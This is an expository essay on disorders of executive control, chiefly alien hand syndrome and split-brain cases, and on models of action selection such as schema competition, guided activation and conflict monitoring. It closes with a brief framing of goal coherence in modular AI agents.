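# Disorders of executive control and what they suggest about goal coherence in modular agents

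## How actions are selected, and what goal coherence means

Executive control, also called top-down control, is the set of processes that let people act on their current goals and rules despite habits, impulses or prompts from their surroundings. Much of the evidence about it comes from people in whom it has partly failed. Some brain disorders leave a person's goals and knowledge largely intact while part of the action system produces actions that conflict with them.

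A woman with an alien hand may see one of her hands reach out and grasp a thing she had no intention of touching. She knows the hand is hers, and the movement looks purposeful, but she does not feel that she is making it and she cannot call it off. Moore and Fletcher (2012), in *Sense of agency in health and disease*, mention patients who use the good hand to hold the other one back. (They call this condition anarchic hand, and keep "alien" for a limb that the patient disowns.)

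Utilization behaviour is the use of objects simply because they are there. A man with the condition sees a pair of spectacles in front of him and puts them on, then puts a second pair on over the first, and is untroubled by this. According to *Utilization Behavior* (Iaccarino, Chieffi and Iavarone, 2014), such a patient notices no gap between what he did and what he meant to do, and will claim that "he wanted to do that".

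Each of these acts is competent on its own. A hand that closes neatly around an object is working well as a hand, but the act doesn't fit with everything else the person is trying to do. A modular agent is an acting system composed of parts that can each do their own job with limited information from the others, and disorders like these raise the question of what makes all those parts work for the same goals. Goal coherence is the degree to which everything a system does serves one consistent set of goals. Nobody is fully coherent in this sense. Cooper and Shallice (2000), in *Contention Scheduling and the Control of Routine Activities*, cite a diary study in which 35 healthy volunteers noted their own slips, such as putting shaving cream on a toothbrush, and reported just under one a day each.

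### Schemas, triggers and a supervisor

The most influential account of how such slips happen is *Attention to Action*, by the psychologists Norman and Shallice (1980). It starts from the observation that people perform most actions, such as walking, brushing away an insect or changing gear, with little or no deliberate attention. The unit of this routine behaviour is the schema, a learned action routine that a suitable cue can trigger. Schemas are nested. Once the schema for driving is running, it readies the schemas for steering, braking and overtaking, and each of those readies smaller ones.

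Each schema has an activation value, a single number that sums up everything for and against selecting it. A larger schema that contains it raises the value, as does a good match between the surroundings and the schema's trigger conditions. Other active schemas lower it, above all those that need the same hand or mental resources. When the value passes a threshold, the schema takes control of action and keeps it until it has reached its goal, something switches it off, or a stronger schema takes over a resource it needs. Norman and Shallice call this process of mutual inhibition and selection "contention scheduling".

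Contention scheduling alone would leave a person's actions to habit and circumstance, so Norman and Shallice add a supervisory system. It can raise or lower the activation of schemas but cannot select one, and when its attention lapses the activations drift back to where they were. They expect people to need it for planning, for troubleshooting, for new or dangerous tasks, and for overcoming a strong habit or a temptation. One man in their paper went to the garage to drive to work and found himself putting on his gardening boots. They call this a capture error, in which a more practised routine replaces an intended one that shares features with it. One of the two theorists also reports that he had decided against another bite of a very rich cake, but ate it when his attention lapsed for a moment.

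### A toy competition

A small example with invented numbers makes the mechanism easier to see. A cup of tea stands on a table, and a doctor has asked the patient to pass it across. The sight of the cup triggers two schemas, drinking and passing. Drinking is the stronger habit, so the cup gives it 0.8 units of activation and gives passing only 0.4. The goal of doing what the doctor asked adds a bias of 0.6 to passing. Each schema also inhibits the other, by half of its own activation. Once the two have settled, their activations satisfy

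drinking = 0.8 − 0.5 × passing

passing = 0.4 + bias − 0.5 × drinking

with zero as the lowest possible value. A schema takes control if it settles above 0.5.

| Goal bias | Drinking | Passing | What the patient does | Product of the two activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | passes the cup | 0.32 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | drinks | 0.24 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0 | drinks | 0 |

With the full bias, the weaker habit is selected. Without it, the patient drinks the tea, although both schemas and both cue strengths are unchanged. The middle row is perhaps more interesting because it shows that a goal can fail to control an action without disappearing. The patient drinks even though the goal is still present and has some influence.

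The wrong action can also win if the bias stays at 0.6 but the cue strength of drinking rises from 0.8 to 1.4. Drinking then wins by 1.2 to 0.4. Caso and Cooper (2020), in *A neurally plausible schema-theoretic approach to modelling cognitive dysfunction and neurophysiological markers*, likewise explain that the theory can produce utilization behaviour by strengthening excitation from the surroundings or by weakening excitation from above. So seeing a patient drink the tea is not enough to tell which of the two has happened.

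Norman and Shallice used the theory to explain why people with damage to the front of the brain tend both to persist with a response that is no longer right and to be unusually distractible, which seem like opposite problems. If the supervisor is not working, a schema much stronger than its rivals will be hard to displace, so the person persists. When several schemas have similar strength, they will keep displacing one another, so the person is easily distracted.

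The theory existed only in words for twenty years, until Cooper and Shallice turned it into a computer program that could carry out an everyday task step by step. When they damaged the program, its errors qualitatively resembled those of patients with action disorganisation syndrome, who often make mistakes in everyday routines. One such patient, HH, had damage to the inner surface of both frontal lobes. Over 28 filmed breakfasts, he put oatmeal into his coffee mug nine times and butter twice, though he had no trouble recognising objects. The simulation shows that the theory can work as a mechanism, but it does not show that the brain uses it.

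### Goals as activity that has to last

*An Integrative Theory of Prefrontal Cortex Function* (Miller and Cohen, 2001) proposes the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobes, as the physical basis for a supervisor. In this theory, often called guided activation, the prefrontal cortex holds a goal as a pattern of ongoing neural activity, which sends extra excitation to the pathways elsewhere in the brain that serve the goal.

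In the toy example, neurons now have to maintain the 0.6 bias from moment to moment. Miller and Cohen give the example of a visitor to England who is used to looking left before crossing a road. While activity representing "this is England" lasts, it favours looking right. If the activity subsides, the visitor looks left again, which corresponds to moving from the top row of the table to the bottom. Each successful crossing also strengthens the pathway for looking right. Similarly, if practice raised the cue strength of passing from 0.4 to 1.0, the patient would pass the cup without any bias. He would then also tend to pass cups he wanted to drink from, and would need a bias towards drinking to stop himself.

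Miller and Cohen compare prefrontal cortex to a railway operator who sets the switches that direct the trains. Prefrontal cortex helps select the path from seeing the cup to moving the hand, but the path does not run through it. This would explain why damage there usually leaves the components of an action intact but disrupts their arrangement, as in a patient who stirred his coffee and then added the cream.

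Two animal experiments in their review bear directly on the theory. In the first, monkeys had to remember a picture while other pictures came and went. Neurons in prefrontal cortex stayed active for the remembered picture throughout, whereas neurons in visual areas further back lost that activity as soon as another picture appeared. In the second, Tomita and colleagues tested whether signals travel from prefrontal cortex down to visual areas. They cut the fibres between the visual areas of the two hemispheres, so that a cue shown to one side could not pass directly to the other. After a delay, neurons on the side that had not been shown the cue still came to reflect the memory it called up. When the experimenters also cut the link between the two prefrontal cortices, that activity disappeared and the monkeys performed worse.

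### Knowing when to step in

Neither a supervisor nor a stored goal explains how the brain detects that it needs more control. Botvinick, Braver and colleagues (2001), in *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control*, complained that without such an explanation control remains a homunculus, a little man in the head who "just knows" when to intervene. They proposed that the brain measures conflict, which they define as the simultaneous activation of responses that inhibit each other. For two responses the formula is

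conflict = activation of one × activation of the other × strength of the inhibition between them.

The measure is zero when only one response is active and grows as both become active. They borrowed it from the physics-inspired theory of neural networks, where it is called Hopfield energy. They chose it over an older measure based on entropy because using entropy would have required turning activations into probabilities. In the toy example the strength of inhibition is always 0.5, so conflict is half the product in the last column of the table.

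In the middle row, where a weak goal loses to a strong habit, conflict is high, and a system that responded by strengthening the goal would do better next time. In the bottom row, where the goal contributes nothing, conflict is zero once the activations have settled, so nothing triggers a correction. A monitor of this kind can therefore help correct a goal that is too weak, but it can't detect that one is missing. That fits the man with the spectacles, who notices nothing wrong. It fits the woman with the alien hand less well, because she reports a clash between a movement and her intention, and the formula contains only rival responses.

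The measure is also flawed because it can give the same score to an even competition and a lopsided one. Activations of 0.3 and 0.3 have a product of 0.09, and so do activations of 0.1 and 0.9.

Botvinick and colleagues place the monitor in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobe. Brain scans show that it is active when people do the Stroop task, in which they must name the ink colour of a word, such as GREEN printed in red, despite the habit of reading the word. It is also active when people have to choose among several equally good answers, and when they make mistakes. In one study, people had to think of a verb to go with each noun on a list. The activity disappeared once they had rehearsed their answers and returned when they were given a new list. Miller and Cohen describe a Stroop experiment that separates the monitor from the goal. Between the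 instruction and the word, activity rose in prefrontal cortex, more so when the instruction was to name the colour. The cingulate responded only when the word appeared, and more strongly if the word and colour clashed.

Even so, according to the review *The Role of Subjective Experiences in Conflict Tasks*, it is highly debated whether the region detects conflict or something that tends to accompany it, such as time spent on the task or the likelihood of error. Despite this doubt, *Error‐Related Brain Activity Indicates Immediate Auto‐Cancellation of Action Slips* still uses the formula, the product of two activations, in its simulations. It also presents evidence that the brain actively cancels a wrong response soon after starting it.

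### Where the theories part

The three accounts agree on the main point, which is that control biases a competition between actions that would go on without it. Without that bias, the best-practised or most strongly cued action wins. They also agree that routine behaviour needs little or no control. A recent review, *Neural dynamics of cognitive control* (2025), adds that using control on a thoroughly learned task can be counterproductive, so the brain must also somehow work out when the benefits of control outweigh its drawbacks.

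The two accounts differ on how an unwanted action is suppressed. In Norman and Shallice's model, the supervisor can inhibit the unwanted schema directly. In Miller and Cohen's, prefrontal cortex only supports the wanted pathway, which then inhibits the unwanted one locally. The difference matters because suppressing the wrong action does not guarantee the right one. In the toy example, subtracting 0.6 from drinking instead of adding it to passing makes the activations settle at 0 for drinking and 0.4 for passing. The patient does not drink, but passing also stays below the threshold, so the cup stays where it is.

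A larger disagreement is over how much knowledge a controller needs. The supervisor proposed in 1980 monitors, plans and builds new schemas, with little explanation of how it does so. Miller and Cohen try to do without such a capable component. They suggest that dopamine, a chemical signal linked to unexpected reward, opens prefrontal cortex to new goals at the right moments, and that the brain learns from success when those moments are. They acknowledge that they cannot yet explain how a person changes a subgoal, such as the next chess move, while keeping the overall strategy. Botvinick and colleagues add a signal that control is needed, which both theories lack, but largely take the other mechanisms as given.

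Some theorists doubt that every conflict between subtasks needs a controller to resolve it. *Attention control in a demanding dynamic time-sharing environment* contrasts theories of strict executive control, including Norman and Shallice's, with theories in which subtasks resolve conflicts over resources among themselves. If the latter are right even for some tasks, goal coherence can arise from how the parts interact, and a search for a single part that produces it will fail.

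### The parts of the brain that matter here

Prefrontal cortex influences the primary motor cortex, which sends commands towards the muscles, indirectly through the premotor areas between them. The lateral premotor area is on the outer surface of the brain. The medial premotor area, which consists mainly of the supplementary motor area, is on the inner surface, where the two hemispheres face each other. Iaccarino and colleagues describe a widely accepted proposal by the neurologist Gary Goldberg that the medial system drives actions that start from within, while the lateral system drives responses to things outside. Damage to the medial system would then leave a person's actions driven mainly by their surroundings.

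The basal ganglia are a group of nuclei deep beneath the cortex. They receive signals from much of the cortex and send their output mainly back to its frontal part. In Caso and Cooper's model, schemas don't inhibit each other directly. Instead, the basal ganglia inhibit all of them by default and release one or a few. The corpus callosum is the thick band of fibres that joins the left and right hemispheres. Since each hemisphere mainly controls the opposite hand, it is the most direct route by which the two hands' controllers can share information.

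### Three things called modules in AI

A language model is a neural network that produces text piece by piece, computing each piece from the text before it. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer places before the user's words. The context is all the text available to the model as it produces its next output, including the system prompt and the conversation so far. A tool call is output that a surrounding program carries out as an action, such as running a search or editing a file, before adding the result to the context. A language-model agent is a model that takes many such steps to carry out an instruction.

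*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper co-written by Botvinick, lists executive functions among ten faculties on which to compare AI systems with people. It defines them as abilities that support goal-directed behaviour, including planning, inhibition and flexibility, and deliberately leaves open how a system achieves them. By that definition, an AI agent and a patient can fail at the same function for entirely different reasons. Burnell and colleagues also argue for testing a whole system, including its instructions, tools and any other AI systems it can call, partly because the components may be hard to separate cleanly.

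We therefore need to be clear about what counts as a part, since "module" has at least three meanings in AI. It can mean a component inside a single network, such as a group of units that does one identifiable job. These components exchange numbers, so one can bias another by degrees, much as the goal does in the toy example. It can also mean one of several programs joined by fixed links, such as a planner whose output always goes to a program that carries out the plan. In that case, the designer has decided in advance which programs can influence which others. Finally, it can mean one of several separately prompted agents that send each other messages, each with its own system prompt and context. These agents may run on the same underlying model. One agent's goal reaches another only as text, alongside everything else in the other agent's context.

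## Alien hand: purposeful movements the person disowns

In alien hand syndrome, a person's hand makes movements that look purposeful but that the person does not intend. The syndrome can follow a stroke or a tumour. It is also one of the signs of corticobasal syndrome, a slow degeneration of the cortex and basal ganglia that about one person in five million develops each year. Because patients are rare, much of what researchers know about the mechanism comes from studying them one at a time.

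*Alien Hand Syndrome* (Schaefer, Heinze and Galazky, 2010) describes a 75-year-old man, WH, who could no longer serve at table tennis because his left hand would not let go of the ball. Later the hand began to grab his face. When he tried to pull it off with his right hand, the grip tightened and he got scratched. At night he kept his left arm covered and the bedside lamp on.

A survey gives a better idea of what is typical than WH's dramatic case. Lewis-Smith, Wolpe and colleagues (2020), in *Alien limb in the corticobasal syndrome*, asked 30 patients about 13 experiences, with a relative or carer there to help them remember. Twenty-five patients recognised at least one. Sixteen tended to hold the bad hand with the better one, 14 had an arm that floated up by itself, and 15 sometimes felt that the hand was not theirs. Only five felt as though someone else was controlling it. Nearly all the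 patients also had apraxia, a difficulty in carrying out learned movements on request. Those with worse apraxia did not report more alien symptoms, so clumsiness alone probably does not explain an alien hand.

The answers about ownership bear on the dispute over whether to call the hand "alien" or "anarchic". Pacella, Ricciardi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of White Matter Disconnection*, prefer "anarchic" and note that patients generally recognise the hand as part of their own body. The review *When the diagnosis is in the patient's hand* instead includes a lost sense of ownership in its definition of alien hand syndrome. There is a case for using two words, because losing control of a hand is different from losing the feeling that it is one's own. But half of the patients in the survey lost that feeling only some of the time, so it is a poor basis for classifying people. Most experimental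 work uses "alien" for both kinds of loss.

Wolpe, Hezemans and Rowe (2020), in *Alien limb syndrome*, distinguish the condition from other kinds of unwanted movement. A tic repeats the same movement, and the person can hold it back for a while with effort. Chorea is a continuous run of fleeting muscle contractions unrelated to nearby objects. The movements of an alien hand are more varied and often depend on what is within reach. The condition also differs from the delusions of control that some people with schizophrenia have, in which they believe an outside force is making them act. Patients with an alien hand keep their sense of agency, the experience of carrying out an action oneself, for everything else they do. They may say the hand feels as though someone else is moving it, but they don't believe that someone is.

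### Three forms with blurred edges

Textbooks divide the syndrome by the site of damage. In the frontal form, damage to the supplementary motor area and neighbouring areas on the inner surface of the brain affects the dominant hand, which gropes for objects, handles them compulsively and has trouble letting go. In the callosal form, damage to the corpus callosum affects the non-dominant hand, and the main sign is conflict between the two hands. The posterior form usually follows damage to the parietal lobe, towards the back of the brain. The arm tends to float upwards, has poor sensation and may feel foreign.

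Patients often don't fit this scheme. Pacella and colleagues examined BG, a 71-year-old woman whose stroke had damaged the back of her right hemisphere. Her left arm floated, as the scheme predicts, but the hand also grasped at objects and interfered with the right hand, as is typical of damage further forward. The researchers traced the fibre tracts that the stroke had cut and concluded that some of her symptoms came from intact but disconnected regions.

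*Alien Hand Syndrome Following Pontine Hemorrhage* (Demir, Karakuş Dilbaz and Memur, 2026) describes the even odder case of an 86-year-old man with bleeding in the pons, a part of the brainstem. His right arm floated, and his right hand reached for whatever the left was reaching for and rubbed the bedsheet when he wasn't paying attention. He said the arm felt like three loosely joined pieces, like a puppet's. He had also lost much of his sense of where the arm was. This could explain his poor aim but hardly the rubbing. About three months after he left hospital, his relatives reported that the movements had stopped.

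### Objects that set the hand off

The sight of an object can prompt an action, called an affordance, and healthy people respond to affordances too. They press a button with the right hand slightly faster when they see an object whose handle points to the right, even if the handle is irrelevant to the task. The grasping kind of alien hand might be an exaggerated version of this response.

*Exaggerated object affordance and absent automatic inhibition in alien hand syndrome* (McBride, Sumner and colleagues, 2013) recounts a study by Riddoch and her colleagues that supports the idea. The researchers told a patient with two alien hands which hand to use to pick up a cup. The patient did this well when the handle was on the same side as that hand, but often reached with the wrong hand when the handle was on the other side. The patient made fewer such errors when pointing at the cup instead of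 grasping it, or when responding to small lights instead of cups. A problem with seeing or attending to one side should have affected pointing as well, so the handle seems to have prompted the grasp itself.

McBride and colleagues measured the effect more finely in SA, a 72-year-old woman with corticobasal syndrome. Her right hand grasped anything that came near it. She insisted that she did not will these movements, and she could not stop them even when she tried. Her left hand behaved normally. In the first experiment, she held a pressure sensor in each hand and looked at pictures of household objects. She had to squeeze with her left hand for a kitchen object, such as a saucepan, and with her right for a tool, such as pliers. Each object's handle pointed left or right at random, and its direction was irrelevant to the task.

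Over 512 trials, SA's right hand was 76 milliseconds slower when the handle pointed away from it than towards it. The difference was about 16 milliseconds in healthy young people and 14 in healthy older people. Averaged across both of SA's hands, the difference was only 39 milliseconds, so the left hand showed almost none.

The alien hand was also slower overall, taking 1,090 milliseconds against 836 for the left, and slower responses might give an effect more time to appear. McBride and colleagues therefore compared responses from the two hands that had taken about equally long. The effect still differed between the hands.

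SA squeezed with the wrong hand on only 10 of the 512 trials, although eight of those errors were with the alien hand. So she understood the task and could carry it out. The handle delayed the correct response but seldom caused a wrong one, at least with pictures on a screen.

### A brake outside awareness

An exaggerated affordance could occur because the object triggers an action too strongly or because inhibition of that action is too weak. The second experiment used masked priming to test inhibition.

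The participant squeezes the left or right hand according to the direction of an arrow. Just before that arrow appears, another one (the prime) flashes up, and a jumble of lines (the mask) replaces it so quickly that the participant can't tell which way it pointed. If the visible arrow follows almost at once, people respond faster when the two arrows point the same way, because the prime has already begun to activate the matching response. If the gap is longer than about 150 milliseconds, the effect reverses, and people respond more slowly when the arrows match.

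The usual explanation is that the brain starts to prepare the response to the hidden arrow and then suppresses it. If a visible arrow then calls for the same response, that response has to overcome the suppression, while the opposite response does not. *Brain mechanisms underlying automatic and unconscious control of motor action* says that Eimer and Schlaghecken, who reported the reversal in 1998, also found it in the electrical activity of motor cortex. Another possible explanation applies to versions of the task in which the mask contains pieces of both arrows and so primes the opposite response. McBride and colleagues ruled this out by building their masks from lines at other angles.

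SA completed 672 trials. Her left hand showed the normal pattern, an early advantage for matching arrows that had reversed by about 850 milliseconds after the hidden arrow appeared. With her right hand, the advantage never reversed and was still present at 1,050 milliseconds. Healthy older people in another study showed the reversal by 500 milliseconds. McBride and colleagues also shuffled the left hand's data 100 times to test whether chance could produce the right hand's pattern, and none of the shuffles did.

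The inhibition that failed in SA's alien hand was never conscious. SA had not been asked to hold anything back, and she could not have decided to cancel a response to an arrow whose direction she had not seen, yet her left hand cancelled such responses without any decision on her part. At least part of what she had lost was therefore a process that healthy people don't know they have, rather than willpower or deliberate control.

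McBride and colleagues suggest that this automatic inhibition gives possible actions a "level playing field" before intentions determine which one is performed. In the toy competition over the cup of tea, a goal bias of 0.3 was too weak to stop the patient drinking when the cup gave drinking 0.8 units of activation. Suppose automatic inhibition first reduces the 0.8 to 0.5. The same bias would then be enough for the goal to prevail, with passing settling at 0.6 and drinking at 0.2, even though the inhibition carries no information about the goal.

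The early advantage for matching arrows was not larger in the alien hand, which is evidence against the idea that inhibition was intact but overwhelmed by unusually strong activation. Long disuse of the arm is also an unlikely explanation, because it should have weakened the early effect too. A more serious problem is that no one has shown that the two experiments measure related processes. McBride and colleagues concede that the large affordance effect and the missing inhibition might be independent, and that finding out would take a large group of patients. They had met three other patients, all too disabled to do the tasks.

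Evidence from patients without corticobasal syndrome suggests where the brake might be. Sumner, Nachev and colleagues gave masked-priming tests to two people with rare, tiny lesions of the supplementary motor area and the neighbouring supplementary eye field (*Human Medial Frontal Cortex Mediates Unconscious Inhibition of Voluntary Action*, 2007). They concluded that these areas are critical for unconscious, involuntary control of movement. SA's scans showed shrinkage of the medial frontal cortex on the left, the side that controls her alien hand, but she had also lost tissue elsewhere.

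Deliberate stopping may depend on the pre-supplementary motor area, which lies just in front of the supplementary motor area. *The role of the pre-supplementary motor area in the control of action* (Nachev, Wydell and colleagues, 2007) describes a patient with damage to the former but not the latter. The patient had trouble abandoning a movement already under way on the side opposite the lesion, especially when responses competed, but was no slower to react in general.

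### Frontal activity during unwanted movements

Schaefer and colleagues scanned WH's brain to see whether the frontal regions that restrain movement are quiet while an alien hand moves, as they should be if the hand simply lacks a controller. They had noticed that a slight push on his left hand made it push back against his will, while his right hand did not respond. In the scanner, an experimenter pushed each hand every two seconds. In a second run, WH flexed and extended each hand on purpose.

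Primary motor cortex and the precuneus, a region on the inner surface of the parietal lobe, were active during both kinds of movement of the alien hand. The right inferior frontal gyrus, a part of prefrontal cortex, was active only during the unwanted ones. An earlier scan of a different patient had also shown this activity, and other studies link the region to stopping a response. Schaefer and colleagues therefore suggest that the activity may reflect attempts to control and inhibit the hand. If so, WH's controller was working but had no effect.

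The evidence is weaker than it sounds. The researchers compared the unwanted movements with pushes to the healthy hand and the voluntary movements with rest, so they never compared the two kinds of movement directly. Pushing back was also a much simpler movement than grabbing a face. Activity in a region that helps stop movements doesn't prove that the region was acting to stop this one. Still, the scans don't support the idea that the prefrontal cortex was inactive.

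### Where the damage lies

BG's lesion and the brainstem patient's were far apart, so perhaps the patients share damage to a network rather than to one place. In 2018 Darby, Joutsa and colleagues tested this in *Lesion Network Localization of Free Will*, using 50 published cases of alien limb after a stroke. The lesions were in the parietal lobes in 36 per cent of cases, medial frontal cortex in 24 per cent, the corpus callosum in 22 per cent and the thalamus in 8 per cent.

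The comparison group was 28 cases of akinetic mutism or its milder form, abulia, in which patients can move but rarely do, and rarely speak, because they lack the motivation. This is close to the opposite of an alien hand, which moves without the patient meaning it to.

The method, lesion network mapping, uses brain scans of 1,000 healthy people at rest. For each patient's lesion, the researchers find which regions rise and fall in activity together with that spot in the healthy brains. They then overlay the maps to find regions the lesions have in common. Of the 50 alien limb lesions, 45 were connected to the precuneus. All 28 akinetic mutism lesions were connected to the anterior cingulate cortex, which Botvinick and colleagues regard as the brain's conflict monitor. Darby and colleagues concluded that one network supports the sense of agency and another the will to act.

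This method is now in serious doubt. van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, point out that every study of this kind draws on much the same table of connections between healthy brain regions. Each lesion picks out a row of the table, and the final map is essentially the sum of the rows:

map value of a region = sum, over all lesions, of the connection between that lesion's site and the region.

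If the lesions are widely scattered, the sum approaches the total for the whole table. The map then shows which regions have strong connections in general, whatever the patients' symptoms were.

In a reanalysis of Darby and colleagues' alien limb lesions, maps made after shuffling the lesions around the brain 1,000 times typically had a correlation of 0.75 with the original. With completely random locations, the correlation was 0.84. For an invented lesion, an average of 64 per cent of the brain passed a commonly used threshold for a significant connection. Darby and colleagues used a lower threshold, so finding some region that connects to 45 of 50 lesions is not very surprising.

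Darby and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. They noted that their spot in the precuneus has relatively few connections overall, and that alien limb lesions were more strongly connected to it than 39 lesions that cause chorea on one side of the body. Michael Fox, who helped develop the method and co-authored the study, and his colleague Shan Siddiqi defend it mainly with comparisons like this. Askham (2026) reports in *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* that the two reanalysed their own data and concluded that the findings are specific to each condition. van den Heuvel and colleagues reply that such a comparison largely repeats the first test, because a mixed set of lesions will also produce the general pattern. František Váša, a neuroscientist outside both camps, told Askham that the truth lies somewhere between the two positions.

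Darby and colleagues also raise a conceptual difficulty with their own study. They chose chorea for comparison because those patients still feel responsible for their movements. But the movements are involuntary, so one could argue that the patients with chorea are wrong about their agency and that a person who disowns an alien hand is right. For now the precuneus is only a candidate. WH's scans do not help much, since his precuneus was also active when he moved the alien hand on purpose. The scatter of the original lesions does not depend on the method, so any explanation of the syndrome has to allow for it.

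### Four explanations

If Goldberg is right that the medial premotor system drives self-started actions, damage to it should leave nearby objects to trigger the hand's movements. This fits the frontal form well, and SA too. It also fits a detail of WH's scans, in which the supplementary motor area appeared among the active regions when he moved the alien hand deliberately but not when it pushed back. However, the medial and lateral systems don't divide the work as cleanly as the theory requires, because the supplementary motor area is also critical for some sequences of actions that the surroundings prompt. The theory also does little to explain an arm that floats up with nothing to reach for.

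Affordance competition replaces the two separate systems with a competition between actions. In this theory, seeing the surroundings starts to prepare several actions at once, and they compete as more information comes in, while prefrontal cortex and the basal ganglia bias the result. The theory is close to the toy competition, and it would predict Riddoch's cup errors if the bias were too weak. But SA's results suggest that the bias from her goals was adequate, since she chose the correct hand 98 per cent of the time. She lacked the automatic damping of actions that had already started to form. Placing the fault in frontal biasing also makes it hard to account for patients like BG. Nor does the theory explain why patients disown their movements, since the man who put on two pairs of spectacles was also responding to affordances and felt that he had meant to.

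The comparator model is mainly about that feeling. In this model, the brain begins with a desired state, such as a hand on a cup, and works out a motor command to reach it. It also uses a copy of the command to predict what the movement will feel like. If the actual sensations match the prediction, the movement feels like one's own; otherwise, it feels as though it came from elsewhere. In one version of the theory, an alien movement has no desired state or prediction, so the patient notices the arm moving but cannot match the movement to either. Demir and colleagues suggest that the brainstem patient's lost sense of position might have disrupted the comparison in a different way.

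People often accept an action as their own even when the outcome is not what they predicted, so a mismatch alone cannot explain why a person disowns a movement. The comparator also explains little about why the hand moves, since SA's missing inhibition shows up before the hand has done anything for the brain to compare.

Wolpe and colleagues try to explain both the movement and the feeling. They start from the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensations and moves the body to make the predictions come true. To raise an arm, it predicts the sensations of a raised arm, and spinal reflexes move the arm until the prediction is correct. Several predictions can be active at once, and the brain weights each by its precision (the inverse of its variance).

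A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows why precision matters. An apple lies 30 centimetres away. Seeing it gives rise to a prediction that the hand will be on the apple, while the knowledge that it is someone else's apple supports a prediction that the hand will stay at 0. The combined prediction is

(precision of "on the apple" × 30 + precision of "stay" × 0) ÷ (sum of the two precisions).

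With precisions of 1 and 4, the hand moves only 6 centimetres. If the first precision rises to 16, the hand moves 24 centimetres, most of the way to the apple, although the person's belief about whose apple it is has not changed.

Wolpe and colleagues propose that lateral areas hold the predictions and medial areas, especially the supplementary motor area, adjust their precision. Medial damage would leave the precision of a grasp too high. Parietal damage could have a similar effect by making the predictions there less responsive to adjustment, so the account could also explain the posterior form. It can also explain SA's case if her precision fails to come down rather than starting too high, since her alien hand's responses to the hidden arrows were initially no stronger than the other hand's but then failed to fade.

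The proposal's weakness is that it is too flexible. Excessive precision also features in explanations of tics and of movement disorders with a psychological origin, so Wolpe and colleagues have to rely on differences in anatomy and in the source of the excess to tell the conditions apart. The account will be hard to disprove until someone can measure the precision of a prediction independently of the movement it is supposed to cause. It does make some testable claims, for example that damage further forward in the frontal lobe should produce longer and more complex alien movements.

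Wolpe and colleagues argue that a movement feels alien when it conflicts with higher-level beliefs and intentions that are still intact. This would explain why some patients disown their actions and others do not. People with the behavioural form of frontotemporal dementia, a degenerative disease that affects the front of the brain, also grasp and use objects for no reason, but they do not complain of an alien hand. By this account, the disease has damaged those higher levels, leaving little for the movement to conflict with.

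## Split brain: how much connection unity of action needs

A stroke rarely damages only one connection, so it is hard to tell from most patients with an alien hand what losing a single connection would do. A callosotomy comes closer to cutting just one. In this operation, a surgeon cuts the corpus callosum, which connects the hemispheres, to keep epileptic seizures from spreading between them. Surgeons first reported the operation in 1940 and now do it rarely, for severe epilepsy that other treatments don't control.

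Split-brain surgery doesn't usually leave people badly divided. Marinsek and Gazzaniga (2016) quote a description of patients who walk with purpose, keep their old two-handed skills, remember their lives before surgery and have a sense of humour. The division appears mainly when an experimenter gives information to one hemisphere and keeps it from the other.

### Testing one hemisphere at a time

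Each hemisphere receives what the eyes see on the opposite side of the point they are looking at, and most of what the opposite hand feels. In most people, only the left hemisphere produces speech. If a patient stares at a point and a word flashes to the left of it, the word reaches the right hemisphere, and the patient cannot say what it was.

*No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which a patient is shown "hot" on the left and "dog" on the right. The patient reports seeing only "dog" but draws a fire when asked to draw the word with the left hand. Patients never report a hot dog. Touch gives similar results. In *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025), the neuroscientist Michael Miller gives the example of a patient with closed eyes who cannot name a comb in their left hand but runs it through their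 hair when asked to use it.

A split-brain patient can do a task when one hemisphere has everything the task needs, but fails when information has to cross to the other. Neurologists call this pattern a disconnection syndrome.

### When the hands disagree

A few patients' hands also work against each other. One man pulled his trousers up with one hand and down with the other, and others have buttoned a shirt with one hand while the other unbuttoned it. The neuropsychologist Rhawn Joseph gave a patient wire mesh to feel with the left hand and sandpaper with the right, both out of sight. The left hand pointed correctly to the mesh, but the right hand tried to force it towards the sandpaper, and the patient said, "I hate this hand."

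There is no good figure for how often alien hand occurs. *Heterogeneity of trans-callosal structural connectivity and effects on resting state subnetwork integrity* describes disconnection syndromes, including alien hand, as hard to predict and notes that several can improve without treatment. In *Split-Brain*, de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020), who disagree about much else, agree that an alien hand may appear soon after surgery.

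The cut fibres do not grow back, however, and the laboratory failures can last. One of Bekir and colleagues' patients, TJ, still could not match a touch on one hand to the other hand 34 months after her operation. A lack of shared information therefore cannot fully explain conflict between the hands. *Hemispheric disparity theory* (Wafa, 2026) suggests that the operation frees the non-dominant hemisphere, usually the right, from control by the dominant one. The left hand, which the right hemisphere moves, may then act against the patient's will for a time, while other sources of unity survive. This fits the timing but does not explain why only some patients develop the problem.

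### What holds the two halves together

Outside the laboratory, the hemispheres seldom have different information for long. A patient can turn their head so that both hemispheres see an object, or say its name aloud so that both hear it. Researchers call this cross-cueing, in which behaviour controlled by one hemisphere gives the other a signal through the senses. Scientific American's *Spheres of Influence* also lists symbolic hand movements. The cues can be as small as a slight movement of the eyes or face that an observer would miss.

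MacKay and MacKay turned cross-cueing into a game with a patient called Joe. They flashed a digit to his right hemisphere and had him guess it aloud. After each guess, his left hand pointed up or down to show whether the answer was higher or lower. With a good strategy, four guesses are enough to find any digit, so even this very slow channel works. De Haan and colleagues point out that Joe may have known the digit all along and had trouble saying it, in which case the game helped him find the word.

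Some physical links survive too. The operation spares the structures beneath the cortex, including the superior colliculus, which combines visual information from both sides and sends it back to both. Each hemisphere also has some control over the upper arm on its own side, though not the fingers. Researchers have not settled whether a hemisphere can guide that arm to a goal without help.

Attention seems to stay more unified than movement. Wafa cites experiments in which giving one hemisphere a demanding task affected the other's performance, and others in which patients could not attend to a different place with each hemisphere at the same time. Yet patients could easily draw a circle with one hand and a rectangle with the other, which most people find hard.

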